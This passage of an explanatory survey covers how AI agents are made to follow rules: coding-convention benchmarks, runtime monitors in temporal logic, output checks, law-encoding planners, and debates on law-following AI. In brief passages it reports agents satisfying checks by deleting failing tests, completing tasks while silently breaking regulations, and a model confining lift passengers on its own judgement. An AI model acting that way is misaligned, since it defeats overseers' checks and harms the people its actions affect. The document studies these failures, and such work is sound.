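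| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents can satisfy many style rules without reading them, because their models were trained on a great deal of conventional Python. But agents can't guess a project's commit format. Django and Flask are both frameworks for building websites, yet Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one. Supplying the rules therefore helped most where the projects' choices were arbitrary.

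Agents still break some style rules. Django requires tests to check true-or-false values with `assertIs`, which accepts only the exact value True or False. One agent used `assertTrue`, which accepts anything Python treats as true, such as a non-empty list. The project's tests passed, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted the patch as a complete success.

Giving agents access to the rules raised their overall compliance by almost nine percentage points but barely changed the share of problems they solved. For example, the compliance of GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent rose from 51.8% to 67.6%, while its success rate fell from 78.6% to 77.6%.

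The compliance rates are approximate. Two reviewers accepted 87% of the checking programs they sampled, and Dang and colleagues classify 64% of all checks as approximations of the written rule. The benchmark also takes its rules from the projects' latest documentation, while the tasks come from older versions of the code. An agent that copied the style of the surrounding code could break a rule the project adopted later.

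### Why do maintainers reject agents' work?

If conventions matter to maintainers, we would expect some pull requests from agents to be rejected for breaking them. Rejections are hard to interpret, though, because maintainers often don't explain them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it sampled.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejections. Technical failures accounted for 35.7%, and another 31.2% had reasons such as duplicate work, inactivity or submission in the wrong place. The remaining 33.1% had no identifiable reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covered 600 rejections. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of these pull requests, which was the largest group. Another 22% were rejected for problems with the code, and 4% for adding features that the maintainers didn't want.

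None of these categories consists only of pull requests that broke a convention. A duplicate pull request may break a rule to search for existing work first, or two people may have submitted the same fix on the same day. A maintainer may have ignored an abandoned pull request as a silent sanction or because they were busy. Some rejections involve a clear norm, as when maintainers ask for a signed contributor licence agreement. An agent can't meet that requirement by improving its code, because someone with the authority to sign the agreement has to sign it.

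### Rules in prose and rules in a linter

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a context file has no built-in check that an agent followed its rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. To follow a prose rule, the agent has to recognise that the rule applies, interpret it correctly and still take it into account many steps later.

A *linter*, a code checker such as Checkstyle, reports the lines that break a rule, and the agent can correct them and run the linter again. If the project's server runs the linter on every pull request and blocks those that fail, it enforces the rule whether or not the agent has read it. A test suite does the same for the behaviour it covers.

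An automatic check enforces only what its author managed to put into code. For example, line 4 of the invented file requires a changelog entry for any change that users will notice. A project could reject every pull request that changes the program but not CHANGES.md. This would catch an omission like the one in Jinja, but it would also demand an entry for internal tidying that no user would notice, and it would accept "various fixes" as an entry.

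He et al. tested their checks on 341 patches, each written to break a norm, and the checks caught 302. All 39 misses were patches with misleading documentation, because the documentation check looked only at whether the documentation had changed, not whether it was true.

An agent may also satisfy a check in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by deleting a failing test. Some maintainers anticipate this. Zarzycki found that 4.9% of the context files with rules on writing tests prohibit weakening a test to make it pass.

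Some breaches don't show up in the code an agent submits. In SWE-CC, about half of the violations in successful runs were in the record of the agent's actions, such as committing a change without running the tests. A server can run the skipped tests, which removes most of the harm. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked while the agent is working, which is what a runtime monitor does.

### Policies on AI-written contributions

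Eleven of the 12 projects in SWE-CC have rules about contributions made with AI. Django requires contributors to disclose which AI tools they used and what they used each one for. In the terms used for contracts, the contributor is the subject, the project is the object, the use of an AI tool is the antecedent and disclosure is the consequent.

The disclosure rule is simple to follow when one agent does all the work and opens the pull request itself, but harder when a person uses several tools. Suppose a developer drafts a fix with one agent, then has a second agent write the tests and submit everything. The second agent can disclose its own part but may have no record of the first agent's. Only the developer can fully comply, so the second agent needs to ask the developer about other tools before it submits.

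Agents follow these policies less often than any other kind of rule in SWE-CC. Compliance was 15% to 21% when agents had to find the rules and only 27% to 31% when they had them in a file, so not knowing the rule can't be the whole explanation. Agents may overlook a disclosure rule in a long list, since Django alone has 78 rules in the benchmark. They may also fail to disclose because nothing in an ordinary coding task prompts them to describe themselves.

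Projects disagree about where to disclose AI use, so an agent that always disclosed it would break some projects' rules. Zarzycki found that 7.4% of context files with rules on commit messages prohibit crediting an AI, while 3.5% require it. Of those with rules on pull-request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it. Some coding tools add a line crediting themselves to every commit by default, which would break the rules of projects that prohibit such credit.

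## How are extracted rules applied to an agent's actions?

Developers can include an extracted rule in the agent's instructions, check the agent's output against it, use a runtime monitor to check tool calls against it as the agent makes them, or use it to constrain the agent's planning. A *tool call* is a request the agent sends to another program, for example to transfer money.

| Use of the rule | What must be observable | What happens when the rule is wrong |
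|---|---|---|
| Text in the instructions | The agent needs to see that the rule applies | The agent may follow the mistake, correct it or ignore the rule |
| Check on output | The answer must contain the facts that decide compliance, or the checker must get them elsewhere | The check blocks good answers or passes bad ones |
| Monitor of tool calls | The monitor needs the calls so far and the one the agent is about to make | The monitor makes the same mistake every time the case comes up |
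| Constraint on planning | The planner needs the present situation and a prediction of what each action will lead to | The planner discards lawful plans or certifies unlawful ones |

Suppose the extraction kept the four permissions in the complaint-closing clause but lost the prohibition. An agent that reads the four permissions as text may well guess, as most people would, that it shouldn't close complaints in other cases. A monitor with the same four rules would allow every closure. An output check covers only what the agent writes, so it might catch a message telling a consumer that the supplier has closed her complaint without her consent, but it would miss the closure if the agent wrote to nobody.

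Giving an agent the rules as text is therefore the most forgiving way to apply them, but the results with context files suggest that it is also the least dependable. A developer can add a monitor to catch cases where the agent breaks a rule.

An agent also needs a way to find alternatives, because a monitor that only blocks forbidden actions can leave it without a plan. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, imagine a robot looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors. The robot asks a language model whether fetching them would break any norms, learns that it would break two, and asks for an alternative. It then offers to ask the child's mother about safety scissors. This is a proposal, not an experiment.

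### Two rules about order

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They use only two templates:

```
Operational restriction:   ¬((¬P1) U P2)
Instruction adherence:     □(P1 → ◇P2)
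```

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", □ means "always", and ◇ means "now or at some later point". The first template forbids the action P2 until the check P1 has happened. The second requires every trigger P1 to be followed at some point by P2.

Let P1 in the first template be an identity check and P2 a bank transfer:

| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| check, transfer | Complies |
| check | Complies |
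| transfer, check | Violates |
| check, transfer, transfer, transfer | Complies |
| transfer, check, transfer | Violates |

The fourth sequence complies because the formula restricts only what happens before the first check. After that, the agent can make any number of transfers without checking again. If the law requires a new check for each transfer, the coder has to add a second condition:

```
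□(transfer → N ¬((¬check) U transfer))
```

N means "from the next step on, if there is one". This condition reapplies the original restriction after each transfer, so "check, transfer, transfer" now violates the rule and "check, transfer, check, transfer" complies.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their templates cover the order of calls but not their contents. A check on one customer would satisfy the rule for a transfer from another customer's account, and consent to close complaint 17 would let an agent close complaint 18. The templates also can't limit the size of a transfer.

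For the second template, let P1 be unlocking a door and P2 locking it:

| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| unlock, lock | Complies |
| lock, unlock | Violates |
| unlock, 1,000 other actions, lock | Complies |
| unlock, unlock, lock | Complies |

The third sequence complies because the formula sets no deadline, so the door may stay open all night. The fourth shows that one response can satisfy the rule for several triggers. This is harmless if the agent unlocked the same door twice, but not if it unlocked the front and back doors and locked only the front.

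The lack of a deadline also limits what a monitor can do. A monitor can block the call when an agent attempts a transfer before any check. But if an agent unlocks a door and moves on to other tasks, the monitor has no call to block, and the agent may still lock the door later. The monitor can only prevent the session from ending or report the violation afterwards.

The same problem arises in a program that generates the benchmark's tests. According to the paper, the program discards a step if the sequence up to and including it breaks a formula. Taken literally, this would discard every "unlock", because the agent hasn't locked the door yet. The program presumably treats such duties as pending.

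*Metric temporal logic* adds time limits. The Australian telecommunications code gives suppliers two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email, which becomes

```
□(emailComplaint → ◇[0, 2 working days] acknowledge)
```

A monitor can report a violation of this rule as soon as the second day ends. To do so it needs a clock and a calendar of public holidays as well as the list of calls.

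### Requests that leave out the safety steps

Song and colleagues' benchmark, LogiSafetyBench, tests whether language models take safety steps that a regulation requires but the user doesn't mention. It covers online banking under an EU payments directive, telehealth under the US HIPAA Security Rule, and smart homes under a European security standard for connected devices.

GPT-5-mini extracted the rules and wrote them as formulas using the two templates. A program removed formulas that mentioned functions the tools didn't have. All the researchers then reviewed the remaining formulas in three rounds and kept the 73.9% that they unanimously accepted.

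Next, a search program assembled sequences of calls that completed a task and satisfied the formulas. A language model turned each sequence into two user requests that left out the safety steps. For example, "create user, verify, grant access" became a request to create a user and grant them access. The *workflow* request lists the remaining steps, and the *goal* request describes only the outcome. After another round of human review, the benchmark had 120 pairs, or 240 tasks.

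The models received descriptions of the tools, the regulation and the request, and had to write a Python program that carried out the request. They never saw the temporal logic formulas, which the benchmark uses only to grade the results. The benchmark therefore tests rules given as text in the instructions. A model passed a task if its program reached the right final state and violated none of the relevant formulas.

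Song and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5 was nearly perfect in financial services. In the smart home, it passed 75% of the tasks when the request listed the steps but only 28% when the request gave just the goal. The researchers think the smart home was harder because it had ten safety-related tools, compared with four in financial services. The number of tools may matter, but the two settings also differ in their regulations and tasks, and the study didn't vary the number of tools within one setting.

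A program also fails if it doesn't do what the user asked, so the 28% doesn't mean that GPT-5 broke a rule in the other 72% of tasks. Song and colleagues argue that the drop reflects unsafe behaviour more than incompetence. Their evidence comes from a different model, Gemini Pro, in telehealth. When it received only a goal, it more often completed the task while breaking a rule. Elsewhere, incompetence was plainly a large part of the problem. With goal requests in the smart home, Gemini Flash had an 80% rate of errors such as calling functions that don't exist.

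Completing a task by breaking a rule is the most dangerous kind of failure because the user sees the expected result and has no reason to look further. Larger models in the GPT-5 family broke fewer rules than smaller ones, but Gemini Pro often did worse than Gemini Flash. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

A monitor with the right formula would stop a model from granting access before verification, even if the model hadn't understood the regulation. The benchmark doesn't test this, and its monitor only helps to build the tasks. Song and colleagues mention another system, ShieldAgent, that constrains agents as they act.

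### Three HIPAA rules as output checks

Datla and colleagues tested extracted rules on an agent's answers. They took three of the rules that Policy→Tests had derived from HIPAA and added them to an assistant as output checks, using Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. One rule limited the use of health information to permitted purposes, one prohibited using genetic information in insurance underwriting, and one required disclosure of payments for marketing.

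The assistant with the checks and an otherwise identical assistant without them received the same 60 prompts. Twenty were ordinary requests, 20 were disguised requests, and 20 combined several elements. A language model then judged whether each answer broke a rule.

| Prompts | Violation rate without checks | Violation rate with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Disguised | 0.58 | 0.08 |
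| Combined | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| All 60 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Nearly all of the drop from 0.34 to 0.05 comes from the disguised and combined prompts, because the ordinary prompts produced almost nothing for the checks to catch.

The rates are puzzling because if each assistant answered each prompt once, every rate for a group of 20 prompts would be a multiple of 0.05, which 0.02, 0.58, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.06 are not. Five answers to each prompt would allow all of these figures (0.02 would be two violations in 100 answers), but the paper doesn't mention repeated answers. Repeated answers would be weaker evidence than the same number of answers to different prompts.

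The paper also doesn't count how many acceptable answers the checks blocked. An assistant that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, so the rates alone can't show whether the assistant with the checks remained useful.

Another limitation is that the judge compared each answer with a description of the rule, so the experiment measures whether the assistant obeyed that description. If the description left out one of HIPAA's exceptions, the check could block a lawful disclosure and the judge would mark the block as correct. The judge is a model, so it may also misjudge answers even when the description is correct, and the paper gives no human scores for this experiment.

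There are only three rules, and even these relatively testable ones may depend on facts outside the conversation. A checker can't tell from an answer promoting a drug whether the drug's maker paid for the promotion. Unless the prompt mentions the payment, the checker needs access to the company's accounts.

### Judging a case from its description

Someone has to write the formulas for a monitor that uses temporal logic. Researchers have also tried giving a language model the norms in ordinary English and asking it whether a series of events broke them.

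He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested this in an early pilot study, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, with 80 computer-generated stories about a family at home. Each story had 6 to 30 events, such as a person entering a room or a phone ringing. Three models judged every story against ten norms, including a ban on children entering crawl spaces and a rule that whoever is closest to a ringing phone must answer it. Three people also judged each story, and their majority view served as the gold standard.

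ChatGPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 86%, but it missed 51% of the violations that people found. It wrongly reported a violation in only 4% of the cases without one. These figures imply that people found a violation in about a fifth of the cases, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been about 80% accurate.

ChatGPT-4 was right about prohibitions 90% of the time and about obligations 83% of the time. The researchers suggest that this is because prohibitions are more common in the models' training data. A simpler reason may be that breaking a prohibition adds an event to the story, such as a child entering a crawl space, while breaking an obligation often doesn't. The researchers had to tell the models that anything the story didn't mention hadn't happened. That assumption holds for an agent's log only if the log records everything relevant.

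*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) splits the task of checking a case against a law into smaller questions. GPT-5 first translates each provision of the law into code that defines when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions. It also writes a checklist of the facts the code needs. For each case, a program expands the checklist into questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers them from a written description of the case, and the code uses the answers to determine which provisions the party broke.

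In one Korean case, a public agency gave companies 170 million facial images to process in June 2020 and published details of the arrangement in October 2021. The law requires that people can find such information at any time. A language model without the code classified the agency as compliant because the agency had published the details. Code-as-Auditor checked the date separately and found the violation.

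Kim and colleagues compared it with five other ways of using the same small model:

| Law | Recall | F-measure | Best F-measure among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 84.5% | 90.7% | 87.6% |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 74.7% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Korean Personal Information Protection Act | 80.0% | 55.3% | 43.0% |

The Korean results come from 406 decisions by the country's data protection commission, so the correct answers were set by people with legal authority. A recall of 80.0% and an F-measure of 55.3% imply a precision of about 42%, which means the commission hadn't found more than half of the violations that Code-as-Auditor reported. That error rate may be tolerable in a tool that suggests cases for a lawyer to review, but if a monitor blocked an agent's actions with the same error rate, its owner would soon get annoyed and switch it off.

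Code-as-Auditor's advantage over the alternatives may also shrink with stronger models. On two other legal tasks, it scored 92.0% and 82.7%, while the best general-purpose models answering directly scored 90.7% and 81.3%, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

Code-as-Auditor checks its own code in repeated rounds, and without these rounds the code didn't run at all. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rounds worked best, and that with 14 the F-measure on the Korean cases fell by 16 points. They also say the process can't certify that the code preserves the law's meaning.

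How the program treats missing facts matters more for agents than any of these scores. When a case description doesn't settle a question, Code-as-Auditor resolves it in favor of compliance. This default suits an audit, where the accuser has to prove the case, but it is dangerous when checking an action before the agent takes it. If the records contain nothing about a consumer's consent, an auditor may reasonably report no violation by the supplier, but a monitor should still stop the agent from closing the complaint, as the defeasible rules for that clause do. A developer who reused an auditor's code as a monitor would have to reverse the default.

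The descriptions are also tidier than an agent's logs, because GPT-5 summarised each Korean decision after the commission had worked out which facts mattered. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) uses less tidy material, checking 240 compliance questions against a company's own documents. But such documents may show only that a company has a policy on security incidents, not whether its staff follow it.

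### How much distance is safe?

Driving rules show how much a legal text can leave for engineers to fill in. In Germany, a driver must generally keep far enough from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The rule is clear to a human driver, but it doesn't give the distance as a number.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, suggest that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so it can apply a more exact rule. To translate German motorway rules, they collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined the facts it needed, and wrote it in metric temporal logic. The ordinary-language version lets lawyers check the rule before it is written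 in logic. The team then tested the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

For the following-distance rule, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use a formula that can be written as

```
d = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v·t
```

where v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, b and c are the hardest braking that each can manage, and t is the car's reaction time. The first two terms are the distances the vehicles need to stop, and the third is how far the car travels before it starts braking. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder.

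Lin and colleagues set b to 6 m/s² and t to 0.4 seconds. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The other values in this table are illustrative:

| Braking of the vehicle ahead (c) | Reaction time (t) | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 75 − 56.25 + 12 = 30.75 m |
| 10 m/s² | 0.4 s | 75 − 45 + 12 = 42 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1 s | 75 − 56.25 + 30 = 48.75 m |

A car 35 metres behind complies with the first version of the rule and breaks the other two. The statute doesn't specify which version is right. If the engineers choose 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the monitor will report that the car is complying with the law when the car is too close to stop in time.

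The rule needs other quantities too. When another vehicle cuts in, the gap may become too short through no fault of the car behind. Maierhofer and colleagues give the car behind a "predefined time" to restore the distance, and someone has to choose that time too. A separate rule against braking abruptly without reason needs a threshold for "abruptly". "Stopped" also needs a definition because sensors are imprecise. Lin and colleagues count a car as stationary below 0.1 m/s.

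Researchers have since formalized rules for other settings. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions with and without traffic lights, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists work on dual carriageways and marine law. Researchers have also begun using language models to translate rules into logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites one such system, TR2MTL (2024), which writes traffic rules in metric temporal logic. Even if such a system produced the right formula for following distance, it could still have no basis in the statute for the values of b, c and t.

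### Rules inside a planner

SanDRA uses traffic rules to constrain a car's planning. A language model receives a description of the traffic and suggests several manoeuvres in order of preference. Starting with the first, a program calculates the *reachable set*, the positions and speeds the car could have at each moment while carrying out the manoeuvre, avoiding other vehicles and obeying the rules. If the set becomes empty within the planning period, the program rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If it rejects them all, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, such as stopping.

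The program calculates a set that is slightly too large, because the exact one is generally infeasible to compute. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre is impossible under the assumptions, but if the set isn't empty, another program must still find an actual path. The result also depends on predictions of what other vehicles will do.

Lin and colleagues describe a simulated car approaching a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to "drive faster". GPT-4o suggested these manoeuvres:

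1. Accelerate and move to the right lane.
2. Keep the same speed and move to the right lane.
3. Slow down and stay in lane.

The program rejected the first two manoeuvres because they would lead to a collision. The third was physically safe but couldn't satisfy all the traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to reach a safe following distance without braking abruptly, which the rules prohibited. No manoeuvre was left, so the car made a fail-safe stop.

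That stop was lawful only because the engineers had defined a fail-safe manoeuvre as a valid reason for braking abruptly. The earlier version of the braking rule by Maierhofer and colleagues allows hard braking whenever the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead. The choice between these exceptions can determine whether a planner finds a conflict.

Lin and colleagues also tested the prompt with and without three traffic rules. Across 800 recorded urban scenes, the rules made it only slightly easier to find a safe manoeuvre among the model's first suggestions, so the team left them out and relied on the planning constraint. The test measured whether the car could avoid a collision and whether the model made the same choice as the human driver. It didn't measure compliance with the traffic rules, because many of the human drivers had broken them, so it can't show whether including the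 rules made the model's suggestions more lawful.

For the same reason, their best-known safety figure uses a definition of "safe" that doesn't include obeying the traffic rules. The program found a safe manoeuvre among the model's top three in 99.8% of scenes on average, and the fail-safe plan covered the rest.

A car can usually stop when its rules conflict, but an agent that handles complaints may have no similar fallback. Suppose one rule requires it to close every complaint within 15 days and another forbids closing a complaint without the consumer's consent. If the consumer hasn't replied by the fifteenth day, the planner has no lawful plan, because even doing nothing breaks the first rule. The developer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or have the agent hand the complaint to a person early enough for that person to act.

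## What should an agent obey: the extracted rule, the text or its interpretation?

An agent can follow the formal rules that someone extracted from a law, or it can read the law and work out what it requires. It can also apply formal rules in clear cases and pass the rest to a person. These approaches sometimes lead to different actions. Suppose a telecommunications supplier ends a long email with "By replying, you agree that we may close your complaint", and the consumer replies with a question. If someone records her reply as consentConsumer(17), the formal rules for the complaint clause permit closure. A court might well decide that she had not consented, and a careful employee would ask her whether she agrees to the closure.

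### Open texture, rules and standards

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that laws leave such cases undecided because general words have an *open texture*. They clearly cover some cases and clearly exclude others, but competent speakers can disagree about the cases in between. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. A drafter can't foresee every such case, so somebody eventually has to decide whether the word applies.

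Lawmakers can also leave questions open deliberately. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a *rule* in the narrow sense, because it settles most cases in advance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*, which leaves the decision until the weather and traffic are known. Rules are easier to follow and check, while standards adapt better to unforeseen events. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that the choice depends on which institutions exist to correct misreadings; a vague standard, for example, is safer when an appeal court can review how it was applied.

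The Sharp agreement contains such a standard: Sharp must not unreasonably withhold its consent to a press release. A coder could write the atom unreasonablyWithheld(X), but whoever enters the facts would still have to decide what is unreasonable. The coder could instead replace the standard with a rule that Sharp must answer within ten working days. A program can check that rule, but Sharp could comply with it while refusing every release for no reason, as long as it answered in time.

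Even people who apply the word "reasonable" disagree about what it depends on. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes research on negligence. Most scholars would weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, but jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is, and language models share this tendency. An agent that judged as jurors do might skip a cheap and effective precaution because nobody else took it.

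One proposal in the proceedings would replace this judgement with a statistic. An AI system would count as unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than all the people and AI systems engaged in the same conduct. That might help a court assess thousands of past journeys, but it wouldn't help an agent decide whether to refuse a particular press release.

### The case for executable rules

A developer can test executable rules before an agent uses them, and an auditor can later trace which rule permitted an action. Two consumers with the same recorded facts also get the same treatment. According to COHUBICOL, advocates of Rules as Code often start with tax law because uncertain tax rules encourage people to game the system, much of the law is arithmetic, and officials have to make huge numbers of decisions quickly while treating taxpayers equally.

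In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) recommend executable rules where requirements are precise and measurable. They cite Symbium, which encoded parts of California's permit rules to automate approvals for home solar panels, and Project Mandala, which explores automatic checks of cross-border payments against sanctions and limits on capital flows.

COHUBICOL mainly objects that programmers end up deciding the questions that open texture leaves undecided. People may then struggle to contest a decision because they can't see how the program's logic relates to its legal justification. If appeals are slow, expensive or limited to fixed types of complaint, people may be unable to resist the decision at all.

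*The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver's chapter from the same project, argues that this would change what law is. Diver contrasts *legality*, in which citizens can argue about what a rule should mean in their case, with *legalism*, in which they must simply comply. On his account, a legal rule needs someone to interpret it in context, and its meaning can shift as society changes, so natural language is not a defect that better technology will remove. Self-executing code acts before anyone has interpreted the rule. In the email case, the consumer would learn that she had "consented" only after the agent had closed her complaint.

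This criticism is strongest against code that nobody can override, and Diver thinks some forms of Rules as Code could improve legal protection. Nor does the criticism favor a language model that reads the law directly, because the model must also interpret "consents" and may interpret it differently another time. A coder's interpretation is at least recorded in a file where the consumer's lawyer can find it.

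Coders are harder to defend when they read the law more literally than judges do. Burdon and colleagues found this literal approach in early projects, including the 1986 encoding of the British Nationality Act, whose creators said they had little difficulty resolving the Act's ambiguities. Australian courts have favoured reading provisions in context since the *Project Blue Sky* case in 1998. A literal encoding of an Australian statute may therefore consistently give an answer that an Australian court would reject.

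### The case for reading the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents no longer need laws translated into code. Earlier scholars imagined programmers hard-coding a few legal constraints because computers couldn't reason about ordinary legal language. Leading models can now do this with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the applicable laws, keep track of amendments and consult lawyers in hard cases.

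O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following agent as one that is loyal to its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, but only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They think the case for requiring such agents is strongest in government. Fear of prison or disgrace may deter an official from breaking the law, but an agent has no such deterrent unless someone designs an equivalent. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak substitute because immunity doctrines often protect the state and its officials.

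The workshop proceedings list several advantages of giving agents law rather than moral principles. Laws passed by democratic legislatures have more legitimacy than a company's list of values, the sources of law are fairly well defined, legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls law a lower bound, meaning that an agent needs more than legal compliance to be safe and ethical.

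O'Keefe and colleagues are worried about AI agents whose principals don't want to obey the law. One objection, raised in the discussion of O'Keefe's earlier forum post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, is that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That is true only if the people whose preferences it follows want to obey the law.

They also propose that the law should impose duties directly on agents, without giving them the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis for this idea. Some workshop participants feared that imposing duties on agents would draw attention away from developers. Others doubted that anyone could fairly find an agent in breach of a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal. Developers don't have to wait for this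 debate to be settled, because an agent can follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, whether or not those rules bind the agent.

A more immediate problem is how the agent should decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own judgement, it may reach a conclusion that no lawyer would accept and then act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, since courts have the authority to settle disputes. But many rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to come before a court. The prediction also has to exclude wins that depend on hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon, because they don't show that the agent's action is legal.

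An auditor would also need to know whether the agent had honestly tried to interpret the law or had found an excuse to do what its principal wanted. Asking the agent for its reasons is of limited help, since Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often fails to reflect what produced its answer. This makes the agent harder to test than a program that runs executable rules, where the auditor can read the rule that the program applied.

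It is also unclear how strictly an agent should obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should probably be able to take some actions that might be unlawful, partly because the law is often uncertain and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. According to the workshop proceedings, people also resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. If legislators wrote a rule expecting officials to enforce it only occasionally, millions of agents that always obeyed it would give it an effect the legislators did not intend.

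### When the letter defeats the purpose

In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller responded to Hart's park example by imagining that local people wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe has little to do with a monument. Fuller concluded that even an apparently easy case depends on what the rule is for.

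The supplier's email raises the opposite problem from the memorial, which breaks the letter of a rule without harming its purpose. The supplier satisfies the letter of the complaint clause, or nearly does, but defeats its purpose. A *textualist* interpreter gives priority to a rule's words, and a *purposivist* to what the rule is supposed to achieve. A purposivist agent would presumably see that the clause exists to stop suppliers from dropping complaints that consumers still care about, and would ignore the sentence at the bottom of the email.

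The same reasoning can also lead the agent to break the clause. Suppose another consumer hasn't answered for three months and her phone line now works. The agent could reason that she no longer cares about the complaint, so closing it without her consent would serve the clause's purpose, but the clause doesn't allow that. An agent that may act on its own interpretation of a law's purpose can exempt itself from the law whenever it has a plausible argument.

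He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it released them because further confinement might do more harm than good.

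A developer could limit this discretion by letting the agent use a rule's purpose to act more cautiously than its text requires, but never less. The agent could then refuse to treat the email as consent, but it couldn't close the silent consumer's complaint. This works when doing nothing is safe. In the lift, GPT-4 could have described locking the doors as the cautious choice, so the developer would also need to specify which actions count as cautious.

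### Limiting how agents interpret rules

Courts have limited discretion. Higher laws override lower ones, judges in common-law systems follow precedent, and a losing party can often appeal. Courts also use *canons*, customary guidelines for reading legal texts. Developers who train models on written principles have no comparable system of review, as He and colleagues point out.

In one study, researchers rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitutions for its Claude models as simple rules. Five open models then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

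That sounds worse than it is, because five models would fail to agree about half the time if each independently had a 13% chance of giving the unusual answer. But for the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the actual models failed to agree in more than 85% of conversations. Five models answering by coin toss would fail to agree in about 94%.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by *entropy*:

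```
D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)
```

Here P(y) is the share of judges giving the answer y. With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97. They took the five most disputed rules and gave the models one of 12 instructions based on legal methods of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no such instruction. The best instruction varied by rule, and for some rules only a few instructions reduced disagreement.

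However, models can agree on an incorrect interpretation. If a developer told five models to read "consents" narrowly, they might all accept the supplier's email. Allowing fewer methods can also increase disagreement, although He and colleagues state that in theory it can't. Suppose ten of 12 methods permit an action and two forbid it. If an authority then allows only one method from each group, the split goes from 10–2 to 1–1, and the entropy rises from 0.65 to 1.

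The researchers also tried rewriting the rules to reduce disagreement between methods, and report that this made judgements more consistent. A program that rewrites rules this way needs supervision, because it can remove disagreement by changing what a rule requires. For example, changing a rule to "Never close a complaint" would produce almost perfect agreement. The researchers' formula allows a penalty for large edits, but changing a single word can also reverse what a rule requires.

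### Rules for clear cases, people for the rest

Chaudhri and colleagues treat the legal text as authoritative and code as a tool that supports its interpretation. A supplier could apply this by letting its agent close a complaint when the consumer has pressed a button marked "Close my complaint", and having an employee handle ambiguous emails. Human agents work similarly, since the law of agency sometimes requires them to ask their principal for clarification. Referring questions to people causes delay, and an agent that consulted a lawyer about every legal question would be much less useful.

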